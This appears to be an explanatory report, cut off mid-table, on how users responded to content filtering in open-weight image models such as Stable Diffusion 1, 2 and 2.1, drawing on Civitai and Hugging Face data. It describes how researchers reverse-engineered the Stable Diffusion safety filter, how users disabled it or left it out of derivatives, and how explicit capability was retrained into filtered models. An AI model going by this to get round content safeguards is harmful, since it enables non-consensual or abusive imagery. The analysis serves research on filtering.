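# How users responded when open image models shipped with stronger content filtering

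## Open image models, where their filters sit, and how use is counted

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Some companies, such as Midjourney, keep their models on their own servers and let people use them only through a website or an app. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with a good enough graphics card can download the model and run it on their own computer. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and brought these open-weight image models to a mass public. Black Forest Labs released FLUX, also an open-weight model, in August 2024.

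Developers of open-weight models have disagreed about sexual content from the start. Some left nudity and sexual imagery (explicit content, or "NSFW" on forums, for "not safe for work") mostly unfiltered. Others tried to keep it out, partly to make it harder to produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. But users who dislike a filtered model can switch to an older model, a rival's model, or an altered copy of the new one. This movement to less restricted models, called displacement, limits the good that filtering can do. Its size depends on where the filter sits, and estimates of it rely on public counts of use that were not designed to measure it.

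### From noise to picture

Nearly all open image models work by diffusion. To train one, a developer takes a captioned image x₀, mixes in random noise ε, and trains a neural network to estimate the noise. The mixture is

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t slides from nearly 1 (a clean picture) to nearly 0 (pure static) as the step number t rises. The network receives the mixture, the step number and the caption, and returns an estimate of ε. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error of that estimate, over an enormous number of images and noise levels.

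To generate an image, the program works in reverse, starting from pure static. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of that estimate, and the loop repeats, commonly a few dozen times. Early rounds settle the composition and later ones settle the detail. Most open models work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end. In the first Stable Diffusion, compression reduced the number of values 48-fold, which is a large part of why the model fits on a home computer. FLUX and other newer models change the network's design and the path from noise to image, but follow the same basic steps.

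The user's words enter through a text encoder, a second network that converts text into lists of numbers. At each round the program makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference:

ε_used = ε_empty + w · (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

A larger w makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Many users replace the empty prompt with a "negative prompt", a list of things to steer away from. *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) found that the most common entry on one large site was "bad anatomy". Guidance can only select among pictures that the weights make possible, so a network trained on few images of nude bodies draws them badly, whatever the prompt.

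### Checkpoints, LoRAs and hubs

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall that copy. The person can run the model offline, where the developer sees neither the prompts nor the pictures. They can also train it further on their own images, average its weights with another model's, and publish the result.

A base model is the general-purpose model that a developer releases, and a derivative is anything others make from it by further training or merging. A checkpoint is a complete set of weights that can produce pictures by itself. Most derivatives are much smaller. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact correction to them. If one layer holds a table W of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a LoRA learns two thin tables, B (1,000 by 8) and A (8 by 1,000), and the layer then uses W + BA. That takes 16,000 new numbers instead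 of a million. The file is small, training takes little compute, and a user can load several LoRAs at once to add a face, a drawing style or a kind of content. But a LoRA needs a checkpoint from the model family it was trained for, so a user who moves to an incompatible base model cannot use their existing LoRAs with it.

People exchange these files on model hubs. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) defines a hub as a site where third parties upload models, which excludes Midjourney. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosts models of every kind. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2.67 million public models there in February 2026.

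Much of the evidence on explicit content comes from Civitai, a site where users can download image models and generate pictures. Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, told the journalist Sharon Goldman that he started it as a "passion project" around Stable Diffusion (*I interviewed the founder of Civitai*). The site opened in late 2022. It later raised $5.1 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. As on a social network, users follow one another, collect likes and tip creators in a site currency, Buzz. They can also post paid requests, called bounties, which set Civitai apart from similar sites, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026). In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 232,164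 files shared on the site up to January 2025, of which 94% were LoRAs and other add-ons and 4% were checkpoints.

### Four places for a filter

A developer can start by filtering the training data. Software scores each image for nudity, and the developer removes those that score too high before training the model. The effect is in the weights, so every copy of the model has it and users cannot switch it off. De Rosa Palmini and her co-authors note that OpenAI's attempt to filter explicit material for DALL·E 2 amplified biases in the output. Wagner and Cetinic argue that cleaner base data does little about harms that arise in later customisation, because users train add-ons on small collections of their own, which they mostly do not disclose.

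A developer can also take a finished model that can draw explicit images and train it further to answer requests for them with something else. This too changes the weights and stays in effect on a user's machine until somebody trains the model again. But the weights may retain much of what the model originally learned. A filtered release is a model whose developer took either of these steps before publishing the weights.

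An output filter is a separate program that checks the finished picture and blocks it if it looks explicit, without changing the model's weights. A company decides whether the filter runs on its own servers. According to 404 Media, OctoML, which generated images for Civitai, imposed such a filter on everything it produced, and a Civitai community manager warned users that it would probably block harmless pictures too. Users can decide for themselves when they run the model on a home computer, as soon became clear with the first Stable Diffusion.

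Finally, the licence sets the legal terms on which the developer offers the weights. It can forbid particular uses, including private use at home, but nothing in the file enforces it and the developer cannot see what people do in private. It therefore mainly constrains those who act in public, such as companies that sell a service and hubs that host derivatives. Even in public, its terms are not always followed. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tend to become more permissive as one model is derived from another, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. Gorwa and Veale call the hubs' own use of licences for moderation creative but potentially unsustainable.

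### What people post to Civitai

Whether a model loses users because of a filter depends first on how many of them want what the filter removes. On Civitai, most users appear to want it. Wagner and Cetinic collected records of 40.6 million images posted there between November 2022 and December 2024. The share that the site rated as NSFW rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

Civitai grades images on a scale modelled loosely on American film ratings, from PG to XXX, and those percentages count everything above PG. They therefore include images that would be acceptable in a film for teenagers as well as pornography. The site's grading also relies partly on automatic classifiers, which wrongly flag women more often than men, and the study's sample showed about six women for every man. The 80% figure is therefore an upper limit on explicit content in the ordinary sense, and the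 true share may be much lower.

The rise was also uneven. The data include only 26,789 images from January 2023. From February to December of that year, the share moved between 45% and 58%. It then climbed from 59% in January 2024 to 81% in July and stayed near that level. Other uses grew too. Between January 2023 and December 2024, the monthly number of PG images grew about 72-fold, while the number rated above PG grew about 400-fold.

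The *Civiverse* dataset, from an overlapping team, covers 6.5 million images from October 2023 to April 2024 and shows the share rising from 55% to 73%. This is probably the share of images rated above PG, as in the later study, because the two sets of monthly figures match almost exactly. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues, however, describe it as content rated above PG-13. Both datasets draw on the same site's records, so neither independently confirms the other.

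Explicit content also tends to get more attention, though how much more depends on the measure. *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 87,042 models and 2.7 million images posted up to December 2023. Explicit images drew 1.18 times the views of other images and 1.63 times the favourites, but slightly fewer comments. The gap was much wider for models, with those that Civitai labels as explicit averaging 3.3 times the downloads of the rest. Under 9% of all models had that label, however, and 88% of the explicit images came from models without it. Many of these users seem to want a general-purpose model that does not block explicit images, and a count of specialised explicit models misses that demand.

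Civitai's posters are an unusual group, however. The site had about 10 million visitors a month in late 2023, but Wei and colleagues found only 52,546 accounts that had ever posted an image, about 0.5% as many. Data on posts exclude people who keep their pictures to themselves and businesses that generate product shots. Posters also respond to likes and Buzz, which favour eye-catching images. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues add that services such as DALL·E and Adobe Firefly forbid explicit content, so people who want it may gather on platforms that host open models. Prompt data support this. On a scale from 0 to 1 for explicit or otherwise objectionable text, Civitai prompts averaged 0.286 in Wei and colleagues' comparison, against 0.007 for Midjourney and 0.005 for Stable Diffusion's Discord server.

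Such demand is not limited to Civitai. *Stylebreeder* (2024) compares classifier scores for its own collection of AI-generated pictures with an earlier study's results for other collections, including one from that same Discord server, and reports a substantial amount of potentially explicit material in both. Evidently, mild prompts do not always produce mild pictures. Still, *Monet* (2026), a study of several hubs, notes that research has relied heavily on single sites. The 80% figure describes what one community displays and does not estimate what all users of open models make.

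### What the counts count

Download counts are an imperfect measure of adoption. Hugging Face counts any request for certain files as a download, even if it fetches only a file's description (*Models Download Stats*). A program that checks every hour whether a model has changed can therefore add more downloads than a great many people. In the snapshot by Laufer and colleagues, the most downloaded model on the hub was a detector of explicit images, presumably because moderation systems call it automatically. Downloads can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, as Lambert and Brand (2026) observe in *The ATOM Report*. They still find that downloads closely track other evidence of use, but they studied only language models.

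Hugging Face shows downloads for the past 30 days and keeps a lifetime total. The monthly figure reflects current interest and swings with news and new releases, while the lifetime figure favors older models. In a list Wagner and Cetinic compiled of the 30 most downloaded add-ons on Civitai in January 2025, at least 20 were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022. That could mean users stayed loyal to the model, or only that its add-ons had more time to accumulate downloads. Lifetime totals can also fall. A user who recorded them daily saw one language model's total drop from 19.7 million to 18.0 million within five days in June 2026, and a reply in the forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), called it a known issue.

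*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal logs to improve on raw download counts. It counts one download per user per day and, for many analyses, includes only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. The one-year limit suits most of the hub, but it discards the downloads of people who may have stayed with an old image model on purpose, which are the ones that matter here. It can also fail to exclude old models. The ten most downloaded models "created" between August 2024 and August 2025 include two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which together account for 3.5% of downloads and must be re-uploads of a much older model.

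Likes do require a person, but they are scarce. Of the 967,002 older, full-sized models that Wu and colleagues considered, only 7% had two or more likes. Among those, the correlation between likes and downloads was a moderate 0.36.

A count of derivatives measures how many people thought a base model worth building on. FLUX.1-dev had the most derivatives on Hugging Face in the 2025 snapshot. The count relies on uploaders to name the parent model, includes files that nobody uses, and omits derivatives shared only on Civitai. A derivative's downloads can be counted separately or credited to the base model. Longpre and colleagues credit them to the base model in some analyses and consider either approach valid. If a filtered base model owes its popularity to derivatives that restore explicit content, crediting their downloads to the base model makes the filtered release look like a success with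 users, even though those users are running models that are no longer filtered.

Sorting derivatives by content is harder still. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that matched a list of suspicious search terms, but the list included "realistic" and "girl", and the paper notes that a single term does not confirm what a model is for. Creators choose their own tags, and they may overuse popular ones such as "sexy" to attract viewers or omit telling ones to avoid trouble. Tags also do not show what users do with a model. Civitai prohibited the public sharing of explicit images of real people but had no control over a model once somebody had downloaded it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found that many models made to imitate real people show signs of being intended for, or capable of, producing such images.

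Posted images are the closest measure of actual use, because many of them include a record of the checkpoint and add-ons used to make them. However, they reflect the habits of people who post, who may not be typical of all users.

### The comparison that is missing

Even if all these counts were perfect, they would give only U_f, the use that a filtered model received. The use lost to the filter is U_0 − U_f, where U_0 is the use that the same model would have received without the filter, released on the same day against the same rivals. There is no data on U_0 because that release never happened.

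What one can do is put another model in its place, usually the developer's previous release or a competitor, with use U_r. The gap then splits into two parts:

U_r − U_f = (U_r − U_0) + (U_0 − U_f)

Only the last bracket is the effect of the filter. The one before it contains every other difference between the two models, including image quality, the graphics card each requires, the licence, the stock of existing LoRAs, and how long each has been available. A filtered model can be used less than its predecessor for any of these reasons, even if its users complain mostly about the filter. The substitution is most convincing where the models differ little except in filtering, or where several comparisons with different flaws agree.

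Publishing filtered and unfiltered versions side by side would not show how many users a developer loses by releasing only the filtered one. People who would have accepted the filtered model on its own could choose the unfiltered one instead, so the counts would reflect a preference between the two versions. Hub totals also do not track individual users across models, so they cannot show whether a user missing from the filtered model's total moved to a less restricted model, which is displacement, or stopped making pictures.

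## Stable Diffusion 1 (2022): a filter that users could switch off

Patrick Esser of the AI video company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion, and Stability AI paid for the computing. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, dated 10 August 2022, offered the weights to researchers on request and reported that more than 10,000 testers were already making 1.7 million images a day. The public release followed on 22 August. According to the AI Incident Database, the model had reportedly leaked by then on the forum 4chan, where users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it.

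CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that the model cost about $600,000 to train and that its weights took up 4.2 GB, small enough for a memory stick. Stability AI (2023) later told the US Congress that, by some measures, developer interest in the model had grown faster than for any other open software project in recent history. The company had an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable because other people built on the model so quickly.

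### What the model had seen

The training images came from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. LAION, which compiled it, had labelled images that might be inappropriate but left them in so that users of the data could decide what to do with them. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that Stable Diffusion's developers kept those images. The developers trained the model first on 2.32 billion images with English captions, then on subsets chosen for high resolution and visual appeal. Stanford researchers later found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train many open image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

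Schramowski and colleagues tested how often the model produced nudity when nobody had asked for it. For each of 50 countries, they generated 100 images with a prompt of the form "japanese body" and ran a nudity detector on them. The detector found explicit nudity in 35% of the images on average, and in more than 75% of those for Japan. The training data was skewed in a similar way, with explicit nudity in 90% of the 100 images closest to "japanese body", compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. People with no interest in explicit content therefore had a practical use for a filter.

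The licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allowed commercial use with restrictions. Willison (2022) lists bans on breaking the law, generating false information, discriminating against people and giving medical advice. Anyone who passed the model on had to pass on the licence too. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, criticised many AI enthusiasts for not trusting society, calling their attitude "paternalistic and somewhat condescending". He also told members of the company's Discord server to make any explicit or offensive images on their own graphics cards once the model was released.

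### How the filter decided

The remaining safeguard was an output filter, which the developers added to the code three days before the public release. They did not document it, so *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) worked out its rules from the code.

The filter relies on CLIP, a model from OpenAI that converts both pictures and text into lists of numbers, or vectors. Training pulls the vector of a picture towards the vector of its caption, so a photograph of a dog ends up near the words "a dog". Once Stable Diffusion has finished an image, CLIP converts it into a vector v of 768 numbers. The filter then compares v with 17 stored vectors, c₁ to c₁₇, each made from a word or phrase for something it should block. The measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

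cos(v, cᵢ) = (v · cᵢ) / (|v| |cᵢ|)

Each banned concept has its own threshold tᵢ, between 0.18 and 0.22. The filter replaces the image with a black square if, for at least one concept,

cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ − d

The adjustment d is normally zero, but it becomes 0.01 if the image is also close to one of three further vectors, which stand for phrases such as "young child". This makes the filter slightly stricter with pictures that seem to include children.

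An example with invented numbers, and vectors of two numbers instead of 768, shows how a small difference between images can change the filter's decision. The stored vector is (1, 0) and its threshold is 0.19. An image with the vector (1, 5) has a similarity of 1/√26, or about 0.196, so the filter blanks it. An image with the vector (1, 5.2) has a similarity of about 0.189 and passes. If the second image also resembles a phrase about children, the threshold drops to 0.18 and the filter blanks it too.

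The developers had published the 17 vectors but not the words they represented, saying they wanted to spare users the explicit terms. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running long lists of candidate words through CLIP until the vectors matched. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the filter did not check for violence or gore.

### Wrong in both directions

Similarity in CLIP's space is a rough guide to what a picture shows. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Vicki Boykis says she got a black square when she asked for dolphins for a blog post. She thought the picture's vector had probably landed near one of the sexual terms, but she could not tell which. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz,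 "a man" or "a woman". The filter also blocked some abstract pictures.

These errors are hard to avoid with this kind of rule. According to a comment in the code, a stronger setting also blocks more harmless images. Someone who only wanted a picture of dolphins could get a black square and a message suggesting a different prompt or random start. These false alarms gave even people with no interest in nudity a reason to turn the filter off.

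In 2026, *Monet* tested the same filter by running 34 harmful prompts through each of six derivatives. The filter flagged 34 of the 204 attempts (16.67%), and the rate for individual models ranged from 12% to 29%. Four newer safety methods flagged between 88% and 96%.

That comparison may understate how well the filter catches sexual images. The prompts ranged from violence to political misinformation, and only 10 of the 34 were sexual. A filter that caught every sexual attempt and nothing else would have flagged only 29% of attempts. If all 34 flags fell on sexual prompts, the filter caught 34 of 60 such attempts, or 57%. The real share could be lower if some flags fell on other prompts, or higher if some sexual prompts failed to produce an explicit picture. The test shows that the filter offers little protection against harmful images in general, which its designers did not build it to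 catch.

### Switching it off

Users could disable the filter, and Stability AI was open about this. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the filter as a tool for removing outputs "that may not be desired by the model user" and said people could readily adjust its settings. This treats the filter as a convenience for the person making the images, and it did not restrain anyone who wanted explicit ones.

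Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress from California, objected in a letter to the White House, reproduced by Vote Smart, that users could easily get round the filter and that people were already using the model to make pornography of real people. She asked officials to consider export controls on releases of this kind. The letter dates from 22 September 2022, a month after the launch, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022).

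By then other people were building on the model quickly. One early community interface, stable-diffusion-webui, let users work with it in a web browser instead of typing commands. Programmers also adapted DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model a new subject from a few pictures. They had it working with Stable Diffusion within 12 days and cut its hardware requirements by 79% over the next 25 days, according to Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*. Two of the programmers who did most of this work had no connection with DreamBooth's original team. By October, Hugging Face hosted modified versions of Stable Diffusion for drawing Naruto and Pokémon characters, and at least one for fetish imagery.

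Anyone who built a new interface or derivative model could leave the filter out. Schramowski and colleagues entered prompts they knew the filter would block into Lexica, a public website that had recently added image generation, and got the pictures, apparently without restriction. *Monet* examined 1,141 checkpoints whose creators advertised them for uses that the hubs prohibit or restrict, most of them sexual. Only 45 included the filter, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it. Few people would expect a filter in such models, so the share that include one may well be higher among ordinary derivatives.

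### An optional safer mode

Schramowski and colleagues also proposed a way to steer the model away from unwanted content while it is still drawing. Their method, Safe Latent Diffusion, builds on the guidance formula that Stable Diffusion already uses. At each round the program makes a third noise estimate, ε_unsafe, from a text that lists things to avoid, including nudity, violence, hate and drug use. It then subtracts a correction γ:

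ε_used = ε_empty + w · (ε_prompt − ε_empty − γ)

γ = m · (ε_unsafe − ε_empty)

The program calculates the multiplier m separately for each value in the compressed picture. It sets m to zero wherever ε_prompt exceeds ε_unsafe by a chosen margin, so the correction acts mainly on the parts of the picture that are moving towards the unwanted content, whereas a negative prompt acts on the whole picture. The method starts after a few rounds, which preserves the composition, and carries part of each correction over into the next round.

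Safe Latent Diffusion comes in four strengths because, the researchers say, a professional artist and a four-year-old have different requirements. They report that it suppressed inappropriate content without harming image quality, and that the strong setting counteracted the excess of nudity in their test of 50 countries. It needs no further training or separate classifier. Someone who asks for an innocent picture still gets one, even when the output filter would have returned a black square.

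Hugging Face added the method to Diffusers, its widely used software library for running these models. This made it easy for developers to get, but doesn't show how many people chose it. Users had little incentive to do so, because they had to select it deliberately and it needs three noise estimates per round where ordinary guidance needs two. It appeals most to people who run a service for others or who keep getting nudity they did not ask for. Someone who wants explicit images can use the standard version.

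### Who released version 1.5

Runway released the last of the version 1 models. The edit history of its Hugging Face page, *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, has entries from 20 October 2022. Stability AI immediately asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face employee julien-c flagged the dispute in *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, and invited both companies to respond there.

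Runway's chief executive wrote that the model continued research by Esser and Rombach and that its existing licence allowed the release, and he thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI withdrew its takedown request soon afterwards, and the model stayed online. Current Analysis' *Stability AI Raises $1 Billion and the Ire of Competitors* (2022) describes Runway as a competitor of Stability AI, so the two companies also had commercial reasons to disagree.

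Many people in the thread believed that the real issue was explicit content. Users had been waiting weeks for version 1.5, and one suspected that Stability AI was holding it back until the company could make sexual deepfakes of celebrities much harder to produce. After reading a linked article, others blamed pressure from Eshoo. The timing fits, since her letter came four weeks before the release. But the takedown request concerned ownership, and Runway's reply did not mention filtering. Based on the thread, a dispute over filtering is a plausible but unproven cause of the delay.

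Some users were arguing about filtering on a model's page before any Stable Diffusion model had it built into the weights. One praised the existing arrangement because the model could draw anything and each user or web service could decide whether to filter the result. Several argued that a model needs to be trained on images of bodies to draw clothes properly. Another predicted that a restriction people could not turn off would only lead fewer of them to upgrade. These users cared enough to join the argument, so their views may not have been typical.

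### Still downloaded years later

Around January 2025, more than two years after its release, version 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, according to *Deepfakes on Demand*. FLUX.1-dev, a far newer model and one of the most popular at the time, had 1.1 million. Some of the 3 million downloads will have been automated requests, but the share is unknown.

Runway eventually deleted its own page, but other users reuploaded copies. One copy, Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, carries a note that the model is several generations out of date.

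Stable Diffusion 1 may have stayed in use for so long partly because it has no built-in restrictions, but also because it runs on modest hardware and has a huge number of add-ons. Anyone who disliked a later filtered release could go back to this familiar model, which was still easy to find, and many people already had the files on their own computers.

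## Stable Diffusion 2 (2022): explicit images removed from the training data

On 24 November 2022, five weeks after Runway published version 1.5, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0. The company removed explicit images from the training data instead of relying on an output filter that users could switch off. It also replaced the text encoder, and the new one responded weakly to the names of artists and celebrities. Both changes angered users, and few people built on version 2. Because the changes arrived together, it is hard to tell how much of the anger and low adoption was due to the removal of explicit images.

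### Where Stability AI drew the line

The training images again came from LAION-5B. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the collection, LAION had used its own classifier to score each image for pornographic and sexualised content. Like Stable Diffusion's output filter, the classifier works from an image's CLIP vector, which it turns into a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) gives 0.5 as the suggested cut-off and cites LAION's report that the classifier was right on 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labelled images. The classifier flagged about 3% of LAION-5B.

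A developer who filters with these scores keeps only the images that score below a chosen cut-off. For 2.0, Stability AI set the cut-off at 0.1, according to Hugging Face's copy of the *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card*. That is a very strict setting. Suppose a mountain view scores 0.01, a swimwear advertisement 0.3, a painted nude 0.8 and a pornographic photograph 0.99. A cut-off of 0.98 would remove only the pornographic photograph, 0.5 would also remove the nude, and 0.1 would also remove the swimwear advertisement.

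*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many images such a filter removes. It applied the same scores to LAION-Pop, a smaller collection drawn from LAION-5B, and found that more than 90% of the images scored below 0.2, a cut-off it calls conservative. Filtering at 0.2 would therefore remove less than a tenth of that collection, and filtering at 0.1 would remove at least as many images. LAION had warned that its tags would miss some harmful images and wrongly flag harmless ones, and advised against relying on them to produce a truly safe dataset.

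Stability AI trained the new model from scratch, so nothing version 1 had learned about nude bodies carried over. Besides filtering out explicit images, the company kept only images that scored at least 4.5 on a measure of visual appeal.

### The new text encoder

Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP to process prompts, while version 2 used OpenCLIP, which LAION trained with support from Stability AI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* called this the most important change in the release, because every publicly available text-to-image model until then had relied on OpenAI's CLIP.

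Users first noticed the change with Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name they had been adding to prompts to get polished, dramatic pictures. In version 2, adding his name had very little effect. If a text encoder's training data rarely pairs an artist's name with that artist's work, the numbers the encoder passes to the image network contain little information about the style. The network then cannot reproduce the style when a prompt includes the name, even if its own training data includes the paintings.

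Many users assumed that Stability AI had deleted artists from the data. Mostaque denied it and said the difference came from what the two encoders had learned. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Fortune (2022) also attributed the losses in celebrities and artists' styles to the encoder, and said data filtering made explicit images harder to generate.

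Stability AI switched from CLIP because OpenAI had not disclosed the model's training data, whereas anyone could inspect LAION's data. Mostaque hoped the switch would give the company more control over later versions and perhaps let it offer artists a way to opt out.

Version 2 has a new network and encoder, so add-ons made for version 1 do not work with it, and their makers had to start again.

### Children and explicit images in one model

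Mostaque explained on the company's Discord server that a developer "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model" and so has to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw." The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder and users are mad* (2022) quoted his message.

The argument depends on image models' ability to combine things they have learned separately. A model that knows what astronauts and horses look like can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one. Likewise, a model that has learned what children look like and what sexual images look like can produce sexual images of children, even if its training data contained none. The developer of an open-weight model cannot refuse such requests, so it can only leave one of the two subjects out of the training data. Leaving out children would spoil the model for family pictures, schoolbooks and many other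 uses, while fewer ordinary uses depend on pornography.

This is a good argument about what a base model should contain, but it is weaker as a prediction of what people will end up using. Mostaque himself told critics that they could train explicit content back in, which would again produce a model with both kinds of content. Filtering means that doing so takes extra work, and a cautious developer might consider that enough reason to filter. But filtering does not permanently prevent a model from having both, and it did not affect the copies of version 1 that people already had.

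Mostaque also said that no critic had given him a comprehensible reason for publishing a model with both. Other motives may have played a part. Eshoo had sent her letter to the White House two months earlier. Many users suspected that the company feared lawsuits from artists, and Mostaque did not answer when The Verge asked him about this.

### Objections and defences

Users who objected on principle argued that adults should decide for themselves what to draw. One Reddit user quoted by The Verge called the removal "censorship" and thought it went against the spirit of open source. A moderator of an online community for explicit AI images compared the model to a paintbrush, since nobody restricts what people can paint with one. According to The Decoder, that community planned to raise money for its own unrestricted models.

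The complaint about badly drawn bodies, which echoed the argument over version 1.5, was practical and applied even to users who did not want pornography. Stability AI later conceded part of it, writing in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that its filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Much of the damage therefore came from removing too many harmless images, and a more accurate classifier could have avoided some of it.

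Prompts that had worked for months also stopped working, probably because of the new text encoder. Willison (2022) found that many of the old tricks failed but negative prompts worked "incredibly well". Users could adapt, but they had to relearn part of how to write prompts.

The release also had defenders. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* described a model that could produce 768-by-768-pixel images, another that enlarged images fourfold, and a third that used the depth of an existing image to guide a new one. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version* welcomed the upgrade. One user on Discord found 2.0 "better at interpreting prompts and making coherent photographic images", but noted that it was no longer useful for making nudes in Rutkowski's style.

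Some people thought the argument was overblown. Mostaque compared the model to a pizza base, to which people could add whatever they liked, and said that adding material to a model is much easier than taking it out. Others on Reddit pointed out that the earlier versions still worked and said that someone would soon train nudity back into the new one. But because version 1 could already draw nudes, users had less reason to put effort into retraining version 2.

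### Version 2.1

Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December, 13 days after 2.0. "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters," the company wrote. It said the new filter still removed adult content but wrongly flagged fewer images, and that 2.1 drew anatomy and hands better and many old prompts worked again.

According to the model cards, Stability AI raised the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98. For the higher-resolution model, it trained 2.0 for another 55,000 steps at the old cut-off and then 155,000 steps at the new one. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists 220,000 extra steps at 0.98 for the lower-resolution model.

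A cut-off of 0.98 removes only images that the classifier rates as almost certainly explicit. It restores the swimwear and portraits excluded at 0.1, and presumably also some nudity that the classifier scored at, say, 0.9. "Less aggressive" understates that change. However, the lower-resolution model had already trained for 1.4 million steps on strictly filtered images, and it used the looser data for only about the last seventh of its training.

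Few users seem to have returned. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) tested three popular derivatives of Stable Diffusion the following spring, and all three were based on version 1. That is a small sample chosen by the researchers, but counts from Civitai, which combine 2.0 and 2.1 and cover a much longer period, suggest the same. If 2.1 fixed the problems with bodies and with many of the prompts, the people who stayed away either wanted something it still lacked or had already settled on an alternative.

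### How much nudity the filter left

Version 2 had a reputation for being unable to draw nudity at all. Tests by several research groups found a smaller effect.

Schramowski and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 on about 4,700 real prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, often without an explicit request for them. On the sexual prompts, the share of inappropriate images fell from 35% with version 1.4 to 29% with 2.0. Brack and colleagues, using the same prompts and similar classifiers, found 29% for both 1.4 and 1.5, 23% for 2.0 and 22% for 2.1. They concluded that the filtering had reduced such content "only slightly". In their test, loosening the filter's cut-off to 0.98 did not increase the share.

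These figures may understate the change, because the nudity detector in both studies counted only exposed genitals, and the second classifier sometimes flagged harmless pictures. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) counted other body parts too. In 1,000 pictures from each model, generated with the prompt "a photo of a naked person", its detector found 1,389 exposed female breasts for version 1.4 and 685 for version 2.1. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) also found that version 2.0 could still generate nudity.

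The filter was most useful to people who had not asked for nudity, and they did not have to choose a setting to benefit from it. When Schramowski and colleagues repeated their test of 50 countries, the rate of explicit images fell from 36% with version 1.4 to 12% with version 2.0.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, ran 1,334 prompts through three versions of Stable Diffusion, generating ten images per prompt, and checked the results with Stable Diffusion's own output filter. The filter flagged 20.9% of the images from version 1.5 and 14.4% of those from 2.1. Version 2.1 produced fewer sexual images when prompts asked for them in plain words, but it could still produce images of nude women when a prompt named an artistic style.

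An output filter was therefore still useful for public services. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a thread on the forum of the teaching group fast.ai, someone who ran an image-generating Twitter bot noticed that the filter seemed to be off by default in 2.0 and asked how to turn it back on.

Users may still have been right to call the model useless for explicit images, because a detector counts badly drawn bodies as well as good ones. Someone who wanted explicit pictures would have got them about half as often and, if the complaints about anatomy are fair, in worse quality, while version 1.5 was still free to download.

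### What people built on Civitai

*Video Deepfake Abuse* provides the best evidence of what users did. It mainly studies video models, but it also counts the image models on Civitai that people derived from Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2, and SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. For each of the three, it reports the number of derivatives tagged as explicit and their ratio to non-explicit ones. Dividing the number of explicit derivatives by that ratio gives the approximate number of non-explicit ones.

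| | Version 1 | Version 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit derivatives | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Ratio of explicit to non-explicit | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Non-explicit derivatives (calculated) | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |
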